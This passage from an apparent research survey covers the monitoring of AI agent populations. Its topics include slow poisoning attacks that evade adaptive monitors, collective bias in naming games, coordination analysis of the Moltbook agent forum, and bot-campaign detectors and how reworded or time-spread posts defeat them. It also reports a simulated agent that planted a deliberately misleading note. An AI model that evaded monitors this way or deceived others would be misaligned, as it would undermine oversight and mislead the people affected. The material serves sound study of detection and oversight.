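Helm and colleagues then made one agent turn hostile at step 400. It began to answer some questions with a set phrase, and eventually did so 75% of the time. Other agents stored the phrase and often passed it on. The adaptive chart easily detected the hostile agent's change when it took ten steps, but mostly missed it when it took 800, because the chart's limits drifted along with the population. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack, but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

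Suppose an attack moves the reading by four standard deviations. If this happens all at once, the first reading after the attack is outside a limit of three. After 100 steps, half the window comes from after the attack, so the window's average has moved halfway to the new level. After 200 steps, the new level has become the chart's baseline. If the same movement is spread evenly over 800 steps, the window's average lags about 100 steps behind, so the reading stays within about half a standard deviation of it.

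Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough hostile agents can shift the population by a given amount, up to a ceiling, while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as they like, if they move slowly enough. Adding up small deviations over time does not prevent this if the baseline also comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent of one another and have a constant average, which was not true even in their own simulations.

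They also simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents, using a simple program in place of the language model. The monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents. With 500 questions in circulation, it asked each panel member 200 of them at each check. That requires 20,000 answers per check if it asks each question once, regardless of population size. In one case, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 spread their phrase to 57% of the others, while the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without an attack. The panel always included a hostile agent, although a random panel would have included one only about 10% of the time.

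The chart did respond to some slow attacks. With 50 questions in circulation and at least 1,000 agents, a single hostile agent spread its phrase to everyone and increased the alarm rate by 40–80%. But the alarm doesn't show which agent is responsible. The published version also fits its map to the whole series at once, including later steps, so an overseer would have to modify it to monitor agents live.

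### Neutral agents in biased groups

The methods above question each agent separately, but agents can show a preference in a group that they don't show alone. Andrea Baronchelli's research group at City St George's, University of London, has studied this with the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as a partner.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, usually had 24 copies of one model play the game. At each step, a program paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its own choices, its partners' choices and the scores from its last five rounds. The instructions did not mention a wider population. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama.

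Every model's population agreed on one letter when given ten to choose from, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Some letters won more often than others, even for models that showed no preference before their first round. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to the letters Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference when its memory was empty, yet their populations all favoured one letter over the other.

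The way agents respond to their history explains this. The table shows the choices of a Llama 3.1 agent in its third round. Each pair of letters gives the agent's own choice first and its partner's second.

| First two rounds | Then chooses M | Same history with letters swapped | Then chooses Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, M–Q | 45.1% |
| Q–Q, Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, M–M | 100% | M–Q, Q–Q | 99.6% |
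| M–M, M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, Q–Q | 98.9% |

M has an advantage in every row, most of all after two failures. If the model treated the letters equally, the two percentages in each row would be the same. Averaged over these histories, the agent chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. Later rounds increase the advantage because agents meet M and succeed with it more often. A test of individual agents could have found this bias only if it had included the right histories.

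Stubborn agents that always chose the other letter could also overturn an established convention. The share of the population needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The 2% figure came from populations of 48, where it is a single agent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested individual agents much more thoroughly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words to choose from and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. For each history, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word, using the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. They could then simulate a population by looking up these probabilities, without running the model again. The simulations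 closely matched games played by the actual models.

The version published in August 2026 covers populations from two to a million agents, according to Quadir of City St George's. The million agents were simulated players that used a language model's recorded responses, not a million running models. The four models were Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The words came in pairs that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

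Flint and colleagues found that interaction could strengthen or reverse agents' individual preferences, or create a preference among neutral agents. Individual agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences for "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger populations were more predictable. As the population of GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so an overseer who tested one agent or a group of four would have predicted the wrong outcome.

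Group size may have a milder effect in other settings. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to choose an option given the group's current opinion, in groups of 20 to 500. For three models, the same type of curve fitted the results at all group sizes. In larger groups, the majority's influence was similar or somewhat stronger, and the agents' own bias tended to be weaker.

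In the naming game, a population can reach complete agreement through many small influences, without a plan or any agent aiming for that result. This coordination is not evidence of collusion. The "bias" is only a mismatch between what agents choose alone and what the group settles on. Quadir notes that the game leaves out real-world context, and that mixed models and realistic networks remain to be studied.

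### Predicting a group from its members and their links

The naming-game simulations succeeded because the researchers knew both how agents respond and how they meet. Overseers of real populations may know which agents interact but have only a rough idea of how they respond. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a simple response rule works in this case.

They simulated 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, using four small models. Each group discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. Agents discussing maths problems had different worked solutions to learn from, while those discussing political statements had different personal profiles. The agents exchanged messages over a fixed network, with each tie labelled friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, they read their messages and revised their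 opinions.

The rule gives each opinion a value of +1 or −1. To predict an agent's next opinion, it multiplies each contact's current opinion by a weight, adds up the results, and adds the agent's own leaning. A total of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that the agent will choose +1, so a total of 0 means 50% and a total of 2 means 88%. Friendly and unfriendly ties have different weights. El and colleagues estimated the weights from observed interactions between agents, and each agent's leaning from its profile and the question.

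Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicted no change would look accurate. The scores in the table correct for this by giving equal weight to agents that switched and agents that did not, and to both opinions. The ranges cover all four models and both types of question.

| Information used | Accuracy for the next round | Accuracy for all rounds, from the first opinions alone |
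|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier opinion | 50% | 53–65% |
| Its profile and the question | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| The same, plus the group's average opinion | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Profile, question and each contact's opinion, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ties | 75–86% | 61–77% |

Individual attributes were thus of little use on their own, and adding the network improved predictions considerably. But good predictions also required knowing how strongly each kind of tie affected agents. When El and colleagues assumed that unfriendly ties push agents apart as strongly as friendly ties pull them together, accuracy for some models fell to about 50%. Friendly ties actually had a much stronger effect, and agents often moved slightly towards contacts labelled unfriendly.

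The rule also worked on network types it had not been fitted to, with next-round accuracy of 85–98% for GPT-4o-mini. In groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its accuracy was 80–82% for the next round and 67–70% from the first opinions alone.

Individual groups were harder to predict. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended differently, so no rule could reliably predict how a single run would end. Over many groups, however, the rule estimated how often each type of outcome occurred, such as a lasting split or a change of majority, to within three to five percentage points on average. An overseer could use it to estimate how often a given design leads to polarised groups, but not to predict whether a particular group will polarise.

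### When contact does not lead to agreement

The interaction graph affects what agents do, but the effect depends on the models. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), ten agents played a naming game with ten invented words for 200 rounds, under different rules for who met whom. The table gives results for a population of four different models whose agents could remember earlier rounds.

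| Rule for forming pairs | Runs that ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Only agents with similar preferences may meet, so some go without a partner | 21 of 126 (17%) |
| The same agents take part as under the first rule, but with random partners | 31 of 126 (25%) |
| The same number of pairs, but random agents and partners | 78 of 126 (62%) |
| Every agent has a partner, as similar to it as possible | 0 of 18 (0%) |
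| Pairs connect agents that chose different words where possible | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Keeping similar agents together preserved separate cliques, even when all agents took part. Agreement also required memory. When all agents in a population used the same model and were paired at random, none of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement.

The behaviour of a single-model population did not predict what happened in a mixed one. Populations made up entirely of the model Yi ended in agreement in all 18 runs when the pairing rule connected separate cliques. Saab and Abdallah then put two TinyLlama agents into a population of Qwen agents of various sizes. Under random pairing, this population reached lasting agreement in all three runs, but with two Yi agents in place of the TinyLlama agents, it did so in none of three. The samples are small, but further tests suggest a cause. When a history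 showed the same word three times, Qwen agents always favoured that word, while Yi agents did so in only 37 of 60 tests.

El and colleagues' success with mixed groups does not contradict this, because they fitted their rule to mixed groups. An overseer who had studied each model only among copies of itself would not have had the rule's weights.

In another mixed population, Yi agents met agents on other models about a thousand times when the two were using different words. The Yi agents adopted the other agent's word in at most 3% of cases, and the other agents adopted theirs in at most 6%. The population repeatedly ended with eight agents using one word and two using another, divided by model family, even when every agent was equally likely to meet every other. Asking each agent a single question would have revealed these two groups, which community detection on the interaction log would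 have missed.

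## Moltbook and the public log of a large agent network

Moltbook is a forum, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026, and its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model act on outside websites. Nobody chose Moltbook's agents or decided who met whom, as researchers did in the experiments above, but the posts and comments are public, so anyone can build an interaction log of a very large population.

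Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe a free copy of this log in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*. Their program regularly requests new data from the site and never posts anything. One release, about 1.5 gigabytes, covers 78 days up to mid-April 2026, with 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments from 175,886 agents in 6,730 topic forums called submolts.

The archive has large gaps. The program could fetch at most 36,000 posts a day, which was enough for a typical day in March or April. But on 9 February agents wrote about 371,000 posts, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that they caught fewer than a tenth. Comments are even less complete. Of the posts that had comments by the site's own count, only 23.8% have any in the archive. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a separate 40-day crawl with a raw count of 6.7 million comments, more than five times as many as the archive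 has, in about half the time. The archive misses the most when many agents are active at once, so the losses are not random.

Gautam and colleagues also withheld the list of which agents follow which, because clusters in it might reveal which agents belong to the same person. An overseer looking for coordinated groups would most want to know which agents share an owner.

### The people behind the accounts

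It is unclear how many accounts acted without a person directing them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, or about 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that every account was non-human, though one account's 6,384 posts in 15 days suggest automation.

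An automated account may still be carrying out a person's plan. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can use these files to make the agent spread spam.

Li tried to separate the two kinds of account by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests an agent running on its own schedule and irregular posting suggests a person intervening. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced.

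The evidence for this test is weak. The timing classes were not significantly related to promotional wording or to the owners' profiles. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement, but it could also mean that timing is a poor indicator of it, since an agent on an unreliable server would also post irregularly.

Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports an unusually high share of accounts with regular timing over the first few days and says those agents did not need reconnecting, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect their agents.

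Four accounts in the same data are a strong candidate for coordination. They wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the total, almost all on 5 February. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but notes that their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. The busiest account averaged about one comment every two seconds that day, and all four favoured new posts. Unrelated programs working through the same feed could also comment within seconds of one another, so a null model would have to preserve each account's activity and its preference for new posts.

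### Sorting agents by their place in the graph

A link on Moltbook often shows little more than that one agent saw another's post. When Li linked each commenter to the author of the post, 22,620 agents formed 67,836 pairs, or about six contacts per agent. In the two-group model, more than four of those six would have to be in the agent's own group to make it possible to recover the groups from the links. About 1% of links were returned, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. In 85.9% of cases, the first contact between two agents was a comment on a new post with fewer than ten votes. Dense parts of such a graph may therefore reflect what the site showed agents at the same time.

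Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, used the archive's first three weeks, with 90,704 active agents and 2.73 million interactions. More than half of these interactions cannot be comments, since even the archive's later and longer release has only 1.2 million. They built a graph with an arrow from one agent to another for replies and mentions, weighted by how often these occurred. They then described each agent by five numbers:

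- in-degree, the links it receives
- out-degree, the links it sends
- betweenness, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other agents
- clustering coefficient, the share of its contacts that are also linked to each other
- PageRank, which counts incoming links but gives more weight to those from well-linked agents.

They put the five numbers on a common scale, then used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. Six clusters gave the best score.

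| Yee and Koh's description | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity periphery | 84,822 | 93.5% |
| Active contributors | 4,482 | 4.9% |
| Specialised connectors | 1,322 | 1.5% |
| High-centrality hubs | 66 | 0.07% |
| Super-connectors | 11 | 0.01% |
| Outlier | 1 | under 0.01% |

The clusters group agents with similar positions in the graph, even if those agents never contact one another. In the six-agent table, C and D each exchanged 21 messages with three partners, so this method would probably put them in the same cluster even though they belong to different triangles. An overseer could use the method to find hubs, but would need community detection to find teams.

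Yee and Koh scored the clusters with the silhouette, which compares an agent's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for an agent deep inside its own cluster and about 0 for one on the border. The average over all agents was high, at 0.914, but Yee and Koh warn that the large, uniform periphery inflates it. Inactive agents are easy to group because their five numbers are all near zero. If the peripheral agents averaged 0.95, for example, the other 6.5% could average only 0.40 and the overall average would still be 0.914.

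The division was stable when Yee and Koh resampled the agents, but less stable when they changed the algorithm. A second method, also set to six clusters, scored only 0.49 for agreement with the first, where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The archive's missing comments may also have enlarged the periphery, because an agent looks inactive if the program never fetched its replies.

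### Counting repeated phrases

Yee and Koh also tried to measure how information spreads. They searched for phrases of two to five words that appeared in the posts of at least two agents, treated the earliest post as the source, and called the later ones adoptions. This gave 10,323 cascades, which varied widely in size. Among those with more than about a hundred adoptions, cascades of a given size were roughly six times as common as cascades twice that size.

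These counts show that many agents used the same words, and in what order, but not that any agent took the words from another. Li found that references to "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown, and traced the expression to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A phrase count would record this as a large cascade starting from whichever agent posted first. Shared models and copied advertisements also produce apparent cascades. The method also misses agents that take up an idea in different words, as Yee and Koh acknowledge.

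Their analysis of repeated exposure has a related problem. In one statistical model, agents became more likely to adopt a phrase after the first few exposures, with diminishing returns. In another, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. The second result could arise even if exposure has no effect, because the agents most inclined to use a phrase may do so early, leaving only the reluctant ones to accumulate exposures. The archive also does not record what agents read, so their exposure can only be guessed.

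Yee and Koh also looked for deliberate teamwork. Out of 60,045 technical discussions, they identified 164 collaborations, defined as having at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. Only 11 met their quality threshold, which depended partly on whether the discussion contained working code and tests. Collaborations scored much worse than matched single-agent threads, but this may be because harder problems needed longer discussions.

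### Who changed and who merely joined

Agents in a forum can become more alike because they influence one another or because the membership changes. Suppose a forum has two agents that write about payments and two that write about poetry. Score each pair of agents 1 if both write about the same subject and 0 otherwise, and the average over the six pairs is one third. If the poetry agents are influenced to write about payments, the average rises to 1. It also rises to 1 through selection, if the poetry agents leave and two more payments agents join, even though no agent has changed. Researchers can tell influence from selection by following the same agents over time, but not from the forum's average alone.

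Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, did this with 100 days of the archive. They selected 42 submolts that had enough agents, posts and discussion, and left out the general forum. These submolts contained 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. An embedding model turned each post into 384 numbers. For each week, they averaged the similarity of every pair of posts in a submolt, using a sample of 1,000 posts if there were more than that. They fitted a line through the weekly averages to see whether the submolt was converging.

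Similarity rose in 23 submolts, and the rise was significant in 12 of them after correction for multiple tests. It fell significantly in eight. Posts converged most in small, specialised forums, such as one about the digital currency USDC. Across all 42 submolts combined, posts became slightly less similar over the same period.

To check that these trends depended on time, Li and colleagues shuffled the dates of posts within each submolt 1,000 times. In 22 submolts, the real trend was steeper than in every shuffle. That is nearly as many as had a rising trend, and well above the 12 that passed the first test. The count is probably higher because shuffling individual posts treats them as independent. If one agent posts fifty similar advertisements in a week, the shuffle scatters them over four months, which makes the real sequence look unusual. Shuffling dates can show that a forum changed,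 but it can't show whether the individual members changed.

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. In most of the 31 submolts with enough of these agents to analyze, they did not become more alike. None of the submolts that had converged overall showed significant convergence among its long-term members.

New arrivals, by contrast, already posted much like the submolts they joined. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the centre of the chosen submolt, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other submolt. Agents whose posts were closer to the centre stayed longer, but only by about two days (3.69 weeks against 3.40). Li and colleagues conclude that posts within each submolt grew more alike mainly because of which agents joined and left.

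This is good evidence against slow mutual influence, but fast influence remains possible. Agents can read a forum before they first post, so part of a newcomer's fit could come from imitating what it has just read. Long-term members may also have adapted in their first days and changed little afterward. Agents' public descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' fit, but the archive does not contain their private instructions, which could explain much more. Shalizi and Thomas warned about unrecorded traits of this kind. Following one agent over time removes the effect of fixed traits, but an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions at any point.

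### Changes in the population as a whole

Some overseers may be able to sample what agents write but not follow individual agents. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, tested a monitor for this situation on Moltbook. About every six hours in April and May, it took up to 250 posts from each of three age ranges: under 2 hours, 3–8 hours and 12–24 hours old. It converted the title and first 300 characters of each post into an embedding, then stored only averages and word counts. This takes much less storage than a full archive, and the monitor can run while events unfold.

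The average content of the posts changed quickly. The raw averages of consecutive samples had a similarity of about 0.96, but most of this came from features common to all Moltbook posts. With those features removed, the similarity was 0.36–0.39. After also correcting for slow trends, a similarity of 0.07–0.09 remained between samples three to four days apart.

Several other patterns turned out to be products of the method. Vocabulary seemed more varied in larger samples, so Kopteva had to compare equal numbers of words. Kopteva also found an apparent cycle in one measure after removing a straight-line trend from the data, but not after subtracting each month's average instead. An overseer who had tried only the first correction might have reported a cycle that didn't exist.

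Kopteva says the monitor cannot identify what causes a change. Agents may be responding to earlier posts, or to the same news story, platform event or task. An outside cause that changes only over many days can't explain similarity that fades within hours, but fast-moving news can. The texts also don't show how a change travelled from one agent to another. To trace this, Kopteva would need each post's own embedding, lasting identifiers for posts and agents, links from later posts to earlier ones, and an independent record of outside events. The public archive already has the identifiers and some of the reply links.

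### A simulation with a complete log

Researchers who run the population themselves can record much more. In *TerraLingua* (2026), each simulation started with 20 agents on a grid, where they searched for food, sent messages, reproduced and died. They could also leave "artifacts", written notes that other agents could read and edit. The researchers recorded every encounter, message, gift and theft, as well as each agent's parent, and built the interaction graph from all of these records.

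They gave each type of event a weight: 0.1 for an encounter, 0.5 for a message, 1 for a gift or theft of energy, 5 for exchanging an artifact and 10 for being parent and child. They then searched for communities with a label-passing algorithm. Each agent starts with its own label and repeatedly collects the labels most common among its neighbours. At the end, it keeps every label that makes up at least a tenth of its collection, so it can belong to several communities at once. The share of agents in more than one community was near zero in most versions of the simulation and reached 5.3% in the version where writing an artifact used energy.

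On average, 40.6% of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6.0% of agents outside. This suggests that the communities affected who shared information, but the comparison is partly circular because exchanging artifacts helped define the communities. One parent–child link counts as much as twenty messages, so some communities may be mainly families. Theft strengthens a tie as much as a gift does, because the algorithm ignores whether a tie is positive or negative. The graph also combines events from the whole run, so two agents in one community may never have been alive at the same time.

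The complete log also revealed intentions. One agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the path clear for itself. On Moltbook, an overseer would have seen only the note, which appeared helpful.

This detail is expensive because each living agent needs a call to a language model at every step. A full run of 3,000 steps with 20 agents would take 60,000 calls. The Moltbook log cost its collectors almost nothing by comparison, because the agents' owners paid to run them. But the log does not show which model an agent uses, what instructions it has or who really controls it, and it contains no private messages. Two agents on one owner's computer could agree on a plan there and then post as if they were strangers.

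## Account features and coordination networks in social media campaigns

Human social networks have long had accounts that pose as strangers to each other. In an influence campaign, a few operators post through many accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is. Many of the accounts are bots, meaning software posts for them. Researchers have looked for campaigns in the features of each account, in the graph of who follows and answers whom, and in coordination networks, which link accounts that repeatedly do the same rare thing at nearly the same time. They have often tried several methods on the same accounts, so the value of each kind of evidence is easier to compare on these networks than on Moltbook.

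### Judging accounts one at a time

A feature-based detector describes each account by numbers that record features such as its age, posts per day, follower count and whether it has a profile picture. Other features come from the text, such as how many links and hashtags a post contains. The detector learns from labelled examples which combinations of features are typical of bots.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared profile and history features with text features on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A detector with 24 profile and history features had an AUROC of 0.977, while one with 12 text features had 0.830. Combining the features gave 0.981. Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that they contained about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts. It fell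 to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing, when Katyal instead moved the text features directly towards human values. Neither change could affect the history detector, because none of its features depends on what the posts say.

History features may work less well in practice. In this corpus, 46% of human accounts had a verification badge, compared with 1% of bots, so the detector may partly be separating well-known people from obscure accounts. The corpus is also old, and Katyal's edits only imitate what a language model might do to a bot's posts. Operators can get around checks on account age by buying old accounts or slowly building up new ones.

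### Adding the graph

Graph-based detectors also use information about an account's neighbours. Many are graph neural networks, which start with each account's features and repeatedly mix in those of the accounts it is linked to. An account with an ordinary profile can then look suspicious because most of its followers are bots.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) provide the standard comparison of these methods in *TwiBot-22*. Their benchmark has a million Twitter users, 139,943 of them labelled as bots, and 170 million links of 14 kinds, including follows, replies and likes. They ran 35 detectors, though some could not handle a dataset this large.

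| Information used | Accuracy of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Text | 72.1% |
| Account features | 76.5% |
| Account features and text | 76.4% |
| Account features, text and graph | 79.7% |

The best detector was BotRGCN, a graph neural network. Removing its graph component lowered its accuracy to 75.4% and cut its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots found, from 57.5% to 41.2%. But a few of the graph-based detectors were right less than half the time.

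The labels may also favour graph methods. Experts labelled only 1,000 accounts, and Feng and colleagues labelled the rest using hand-written rules and seven trained models. Three of these models were graph neural networks, and one was the same type as BotRGCN. Part of BotRGCN's lead could therefore come from matching labels that a similar model helped produce.

### Detecting accounts run by language models

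Detectors trained on older bots do worse on accounts run by language models. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) tested Botometer, a widely used tool with over 1,000 features, on a network of language-model bots. Botometer was trained before ChatGPT was released and was not set up to recognise these bots. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of language-model bots and found that detection methods that worked on older datasets did worse on this network. The same is true of graph-based detectors, for which *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports F1 scores of 60–70% on accounts run by language models, compared with 85–95% on older datasets.

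Detectors work much better when they are trained on language-model bots. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets of these accounts. Its detector combines profiles, text and behaviour. For example, to measure how repetitive an account's behaviour is, it writes the account's history as a string of letters for original posts, reposts and replies, then measures how far a standard program can compress the string, since repetitive strings compress more.

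These accuracies may not carry over to a new campaign. In one dataset, the human accounts came from older collections, so the detector could have learned differences between the collections as well as between humans and bots.

Even a perfect bot detector would be of little use for finding groups among AI agents, because it would flag all of them. Feng and colleagues left detecting bot clusters and their campaigns to future work.

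### Building a coordination network

A coordination network ignores whether software runs an account and looks for pairs that act too much alike. One way to build it has five steps:

1. Choose an action that two accounts can match on, such as sharing the same link within an hour.
2. Count the matches for each pair of accounts.
3. Correct for activity by dividing the count by the square root of the product of the two accounts' numbers of posts.
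4. Give rare items more weight. A common choice is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item.
5. Link the pairs whose scores exceed a cut-off, and look for clusters in the resulting graph.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. M and N are news aggregators that shared the same 20 links, and 100 accounts in total shared each link. P and Q are small accounts that shared the same four links, and only four accounts in total shared each one.

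| Pair | Matches | Posts by each account | Corrected for activity | Weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M–N | 20 | 400 and 100 | 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10 | 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23 |
| P–Q | 4 | 10 and 10 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 | 0.40 × ln 250 = 2.2 |

The news aggregators rank first by raw count, but the final score of P and Q is almost ten times higher. If the other two accounts that shared the rare links match P and Q equally well, the four form a cluster. The null model of Silva and colleagues is one way to choose the cut-off score.

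A link in a coordination network means that two accounts behaved similarly, so P and Q can be linked even if they never replied to or followed each other. An overseer can therefore build the network without seeing any channel the accounts may have used to agree on a plan, but can't tell from the network whether they had one.

### Planting campaigns in real data

Researchers rarely know who belongs to a real campaign. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore added invented campaigns to real data from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote their posts, with ten ordinary ones a day as cover and one or four that pushed the campaign's story. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then scored each channel by adding up its five strongest links to other channels. They corrected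 for activity because raw counts had ranked large news channels above the campaign's channels.

| What counts as a match | AUROC when it works | AUROC when the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Same text within an hour | 1.00 if channels copy one another | 0.36–0.53 if each rewords the message |
| Posts in the same two-minute intervals more often than activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 if all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
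| Similar wording within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 without distinctive names |
| Similar meaning within six hours, in English or Russian | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, without distinctive names |

Matching on shared links also worked perfectly, but only when the campaign used a link. An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, vary their timing and leave out links. Comparing the meaning of posts is more robust, and worked even when half the channels posted in Russian and half in English.

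For the quieter campaigns, the ten highest-scoring channels included at most one campaign channel, even though the AUROCs look good. In the harder version, where each channel told the story in its own voice, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels to catch eight of the ten campaign channels. If all 195 ordinary channels were active, that is about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

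Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. The meaning-based detector's AUROC fell to about 0.6, even for a type of campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the campaign channels wrote more cover posts, but mainly because the ordinary channels were so alike that their median coordination score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. Anyone monitoring a population of agents that all run on one model would face the same problem.

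In some runs, the ordinary channels could read the campaign's posts, and 10 to 15 of them began to repeat its claims in their own words. The detector wrongly flagged some of these as members of the campaign. An overseer who suspended them would be punishing channels that the campaign had influenced.

### A simulated campaign with known instructions

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) controlled what the members of a campaign knew about one another. Each of their main simulations ran 50 Llama 3.3 70B agents on a platform resembling Twitter. They instructed some agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only those agents knew at the start. The others played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In each of 50 rounds, agents could post, comment, repost, follow others or do nothing.

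The campaign agents worked under one of three conditions:

- **Common goal:** they knew the goal but not who shared it.
- **Known teammates:** they also received their teammates' names.
- **Joint planning:** they knew their teammates and, every five rounds, each privately proposed three strategies. A separate agent then sent everyone the five most popular ones.

Orlando and colleagues ran each condition ten times and measured several traces of coordination.

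| Trace among campaign agents | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density: share of possible links present | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity: how often links run both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Similarity in which posts they repost | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

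The last row comes from a coordination network that gives more weight to rarely shared posts. Campaign agents also directed 83% of their reposts at one another when they had only a common goal, and about 95% in the other two conditions. Their comments to one another became more positive.

Much of the similarity appeared even when the agents didn't know their teammates. With only a common goal, their original posts scored 0.86 for similarity, compared with 0.63 for ordinary agents. That difference is about three quarters of the gap seen under joint planning. Shared instructions can make posts similar without coordination, so an overseer who used ordinary users as the null model would overestimate how much the agents were coordinating. However, the agents may have influenced one another even in this condition, because the secret hashtag made allies easy to recognise.

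Orlando and colleagues conclude that merely telling agents who their teammates are produces almost as much coordination as joint planning. But agents in that condition were also instructed to "actively coordinate" and told that coordination was "not optional", so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing their teammates from the effect of being told to coordinate.

A larger simulation had 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, and each agent acted in only about 4% of rounds. Coordination again tended to rise with shared knowledge, but density was only 0.028–0.048. A density cut-off from the small simulation would have missed this campaign completely. Repost similarity was more stable, at 0.28–0.40.

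This level of control takes a lot of time. Each round of the main simulation took about an hour, so one run took roughly 50 hours. All the agents used the same model and the platform had no moderators, so the results are better evidence of how the conditions compare than of what a real campaign would look like.

### AI swarms and grassroots movements

Future campaigns may leave fewer traces. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes swarms of agents that pursue a shared goal while keeping separate identities and memories. The agents use realistic profile pictures and local slang to look ordinary, and post at irregular times to look independent. Current detection methods mostly search for similarities too strong to be a coincidence, and a swarm could avoid these. Agents that stay active for years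 could also build up the account histories that Katyal's detector relies on.

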